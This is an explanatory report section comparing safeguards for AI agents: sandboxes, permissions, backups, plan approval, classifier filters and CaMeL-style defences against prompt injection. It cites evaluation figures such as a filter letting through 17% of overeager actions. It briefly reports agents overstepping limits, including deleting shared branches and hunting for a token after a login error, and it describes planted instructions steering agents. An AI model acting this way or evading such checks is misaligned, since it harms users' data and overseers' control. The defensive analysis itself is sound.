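A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer or a separate virtual machine. The agent can run commands there without approval prompts because it can't reach the user's other files or the wider network. The user has to decide only when the agent needs something outside the sandbox. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84% (cited in Wang, Li and Tian, 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*).

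A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't improve the agent's work, so silent defects remain in the code. A sandbox also takes effort to maintain. Anthropic notes that someone has to configure each new capability, and that any task needing the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. For example, a coding agent with no network access can't download a missing library.

Narrow permissions limit the agent to certain files, tools or kinds of access. If a rule lets an agent read only one folder, the system can check every request instantly and always give the same answer. At PocketOS, written instructions to the agent did not prevent the deletion, but a token that could only change web addresses would have prevented it.

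It is hard to predict which permissions a task will need. Permissions also tend to accumulate, because each click on "always allow" adds one and people rarely remove any. Wang and colleagues found only two products that let people narrow them again. AI can help write the permission rules, but one tool the researchers describe produced only about 71% of the necessary ones.

### Undo and backups

If people can easily reverse an action, they have less reason to approve it beforehand. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, lets the agent edit files in the project folder without a check, because version control keeps the earlier versions and people can review the changes later.

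Undo works well for deleted files and unwanted edits, but it can't take back a leaked password or a sent email. A backup restores only what existed when someone made it. If a company backs up its data once a day and a deletion is equally likely at any time, the company loses half a day's data on average. The backup has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, and the company should practise restoring it.

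### Plans and questions

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Devin, for instance, asks for approval after writing its plan and again when the pull request is ready. Reviewing a plan is a good way to catch misunderstandings. If the agent that deleted shared branches at Anthropic had first listed them, the user could have objected before any were deleted. But a plan can't cover everything the agent will find, and the agent can depart from an approved plan unless the surrounding program enforces it.

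Agents can also stop during a task to ask the user for clarification or confirmation. Wang and colleagues cite research in which asking for clarification improved success on vaguely specified software tasks by up to 74%. Shukla and colleagues mention a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints during the task over a single confirmation at the end.

It is hard for an agent to ask whenever it should without also asking needless questions. Shukla and colleagues tested their prototype, Hedwig, on two small coding jobs with 11 file changes. An AI judge judged that an imaginary cautious developer would want to be consulted about four of them. Hedwig asked six times and covered all four, while Claude Code, following written rules, asked twice and covered two. For an imaginary developer who wanted no questions, Hedwig still asked four times and Claude Code didn't ask at all.

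The test is too small to show which approach is better, but it illustrates the trade-off. Shukla and colleagues count a needless question as two seconds of a developer's time, but if the developer is away for two hours, the work may stop for that long. Questions also offer little protection against prompt injection, since an agent that has accepted an attacker's instructions may not ask.

### Automated filters

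In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model acts as a classifier that checks riskier actions, such as commands and web requests, before they run. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user.

Anthropic tested the full system on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on its 52 real examples of overeager actions. The system blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions (false positives) and allowed 17% of the overeager ones (false negatives). Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. A faster, stricter version missed fewer overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones.

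The 17% figure is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune part of the filter, so it may miss more on new ones.

Even with a low false-positive rate, most of the filter's blocks can be false alarms. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 actions, the filter would block 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 400 harmless ones. A false alarm usually makes the agent try again rather than taking up a person's time, so the filter may still be worth using.

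Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative and the stakes. The table is based on an agent that attempts a harmful action in one task out of 500 and a careful reviewer who takes ten minutes per task and misses 5% of those actions. All the numbers except the filter's miss rates are invented.

| Check | Average cost per task if harm costs 6,000 minutes | Average cost per task if harm costs 600,000 minutes |
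|---|---|---|
| None | 12 min | 1,200 min |
| Filter that misses 17% | 2 min | 204 min |
| Filter that misses 30% | 4 min | 360 min |
| Careful reviewer who misses 5% | 11 min | 70 min |
| Inattentive reviewer who misses 50% | 16 min | 610 min |

The filter is always much better than no check. It also costs less than careful review when the possible harm is modest, even if it misses 30%. Careful review is better when the possible harm is very large, but inattentive review is still worse than the filter. Anthropic similarly recommends auto mode for people who would otherwise switch off all prompts, but advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes systems with it.

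Filters can also slow an agent down. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues note in *BrowseSafe* that models with stronger reasoning may detect more instructions planted in web pages but add a noticeable delay. Many existing filters don't let the operator choose how many false alarms to accept.

### Keeping outside text away from decisions

Filters make it less likely that an agent will act on planted text. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, keeps that text away from the model that chooses the actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a team's messages and tell him that the meeting is at three.

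1. A planning model, which sees the user's request but not the messages, writes a short program: read the messages, extract Bob's address, send him the text.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It gives the messages to another model, which has no tools and can only return an address.
3. The interpreter records where the address came from and who may see it, and checks this against security policies before sending anything.

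An instruction planted in the messages can't add a step, because the program already exists. It could still lead the model that reads the messages to return a wrong address, which is why CaMeL needs the policies. But strict policies can also prevent useful work. A policy against writing to any address found in untrusted messages would block the user's legitimate request.

Estimates of how much work CaMeL can do vary widely. Wang and colleagues report that it solved 77% of the tasks in its evaluation with provable security. Two papers that promote competing designs report much lower figures. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on a standard set of office-style tasks, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own design completed 59, also with a low attack success rate. *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL completed about 30% of ordinary tasks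 with a small, older model.

The loss is smaller with newer models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran five models with and without CaMeL on tasks that several agents share. They used no security policies, so they measured only the effect of the separation itself. CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

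In a separate set of tasks, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. An extension that also keeps outside data separate from instructions when one agent passes work to another reduced it to zero. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test showed no security gain for that model. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt their text might succeed more often.

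Most of the lost tasks failed because CaMeL commits to a plan before seeing the data. If a file shows that another step is necessary, an ordinary agent can add it, but CaMeL can't unless the program already allows for it. Fixing the plan in advance also prevents some overeager actions. An agent built this way could not have gone looking for a token after a login error, as the one at PocketOS did, unless its original plan included that step. But the planning model can still misunderstand the request.

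Security policies can reduce the number of completed tasks even more than the separation does. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL with four recent models on 21 tasks in the messaging program Slack. CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks without policies but only 4 to 6 with them. The paper's own design completed 8 to 10 with policies.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that policy checks halved CaMeL's success on banking tasks. They also criticise CaMeL for gaps in how it tracks data and for lacking a formal security proof. Their alternative has a computer-checked proof. With its checks always on, it did about as well as CaMeL did without policies, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

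*CaMeLoT*, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds an automatic check of the whole plan before any step runs. Suppose a security team requires approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. CaMeL might detect a missing approval only after the agent has carried out a long investigation. CaMeLoT would reject the plan at the start and return the errors to the planning model to fix, which avoids wasted work and cleanup. Because the check simplifies loops in the plan, it may also reject some safe plans.

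CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as an unprotected agent on a typical task.

The separation is harder to apply to agents that operate a screen, because the planning model has no access to the screen and must plan for every cookie banner or failed click in advance. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found that such plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for text-based tasks. Their version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. They also note that the design works poorly when the steps themselves are in untrusted text, as when a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a bug report.

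Some designs bring back human approval for difficult cases. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes one that covers untrusted parts of a web page with labelled placeholders. A separate model reads the hidden parts and can return only limited answers, such as a number, a date, or a yes or no. If the task needs free text, the user has to approve it.

### Which safeguards are in use, and are people still necessary?

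In a May 2026 review of 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security add-ons, Wang and colleagues sort safeguards that involve the user's decisions or intentions into five groups.

| Safeguard | Papers | Products using it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on tools, files, networks and environments | 4 | 16 of 21 |
| Human approval during the work | 5 | 15 of 21 |
| Written rules for the agent | 13 | 14 of 21 |
| Labels showing which data to trust, as in CaMeL | 8 | None |
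| Automatic checks of actions against the user's request | 5 | None |

The last figure is out of date, or at least depends on a narrow definition, because Claude Code's auto mode compares actions with the user's request before running them. Auto mode also conflicts with the review's claim that no product trusts a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe, although the user can still step in.

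Wang and colleagues argue that people remain indispensable. A request such as "fix this bug" doesn't specify exactly what an agent may do, and a better model can't supply the missing information that only the user knows. They add that an attacker who can fool an agent may also fool the model that checks it, and that a direct rule from the user is more reliable than a model's guess. They also take the products' shared reliance on people as evidence that the approach works.

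The argument about missing information is convincing, but it supports better instructions and clear limits more than approval of every step. Existing products are weaker evidence, since companies may have chosen approval prompts because they were easy to build. Wang and colleagues themselves consider current approval systems badly flawed and want products to ask people less often, and only about risky actions. One such system stopped all targeted attacks in a test while losing only 2% of its usefulness, but no product in the review had adopted it.

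The case for automated checks is that agents require many decisions and human attention is limited. People get tired, which filters don't, and in experiments they missed most silent defects and attacks. Wu, Yang and colleagues argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that agents need too much data to reasonably ask users each time. They gave 205 people imaginary situations and trained a system to predict which data each person would let an agent share. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. When it made only confident predictions, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left some decisions unpredicted.

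The same study found that people often allow too much or too little. A system that predicts their choices perfectly would therefore repeat their mistakes. It might save people from answering the same question repeatedly, but it can't show that the answer is safe. Automated checks seem most useful for frequent decisions with limited consequences. Using them there leaves people more time for the rare decisions that could do serious harm.

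### Three tasks, three sets of safeguards

Suppose a charity wants an agent to draft a leaflet from the charity's notes. The agent gets the notes and an empty folder, with no access to email or the charity's website. The worst it can do is write a bad draft, so nobody needs to approve each step. A person checks the date, prices and phone number before sending the leaflet to the printer, because a mistake would be expensive to fix after printing.

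When an agent changes code under version control, it can work on its own branch in a sandbox that contains no live passwords. A filter checks commands that reach outside the sandbox, and a person reviews the pull request. If a task would otherwise produce 40 approval prompts, answering them at 15 seconds each would take ten minutes. A sandbox that removes 84% of the prompts saves 8.4 minutes per task, so by the 15th task it has saved more time than the two hours spent setting it up. The review is still necessary because the sandbox doesn't detect silent defects, and reversing a change after release doesn't undo its effects on users.

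Changing a live customer database calls for much more care. Suppose a company wants to reformat 50,000 customers' phone numbers. The agent writes a script and tests it on a copy of the database that contains invented customers, but never receives the password for the live one. The team makes a fresh backup that the agent can't reach and practises restoring it. An engineer then reads the script, confirms that it changes only phone numbers, and tries it on 100 customers before running it on the rest.

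If the script would otherwise cause serious damage once in 500 times, and these precautions take two hours and prevent nearly all harm, they save time overall when the damage would take more than 1,000 hours to fix. A mistake that affects 50,000 customers could easily take that long. The company would need most of the same precautions for a script written by a person, so the two hours aren't entirely due to using an agent.
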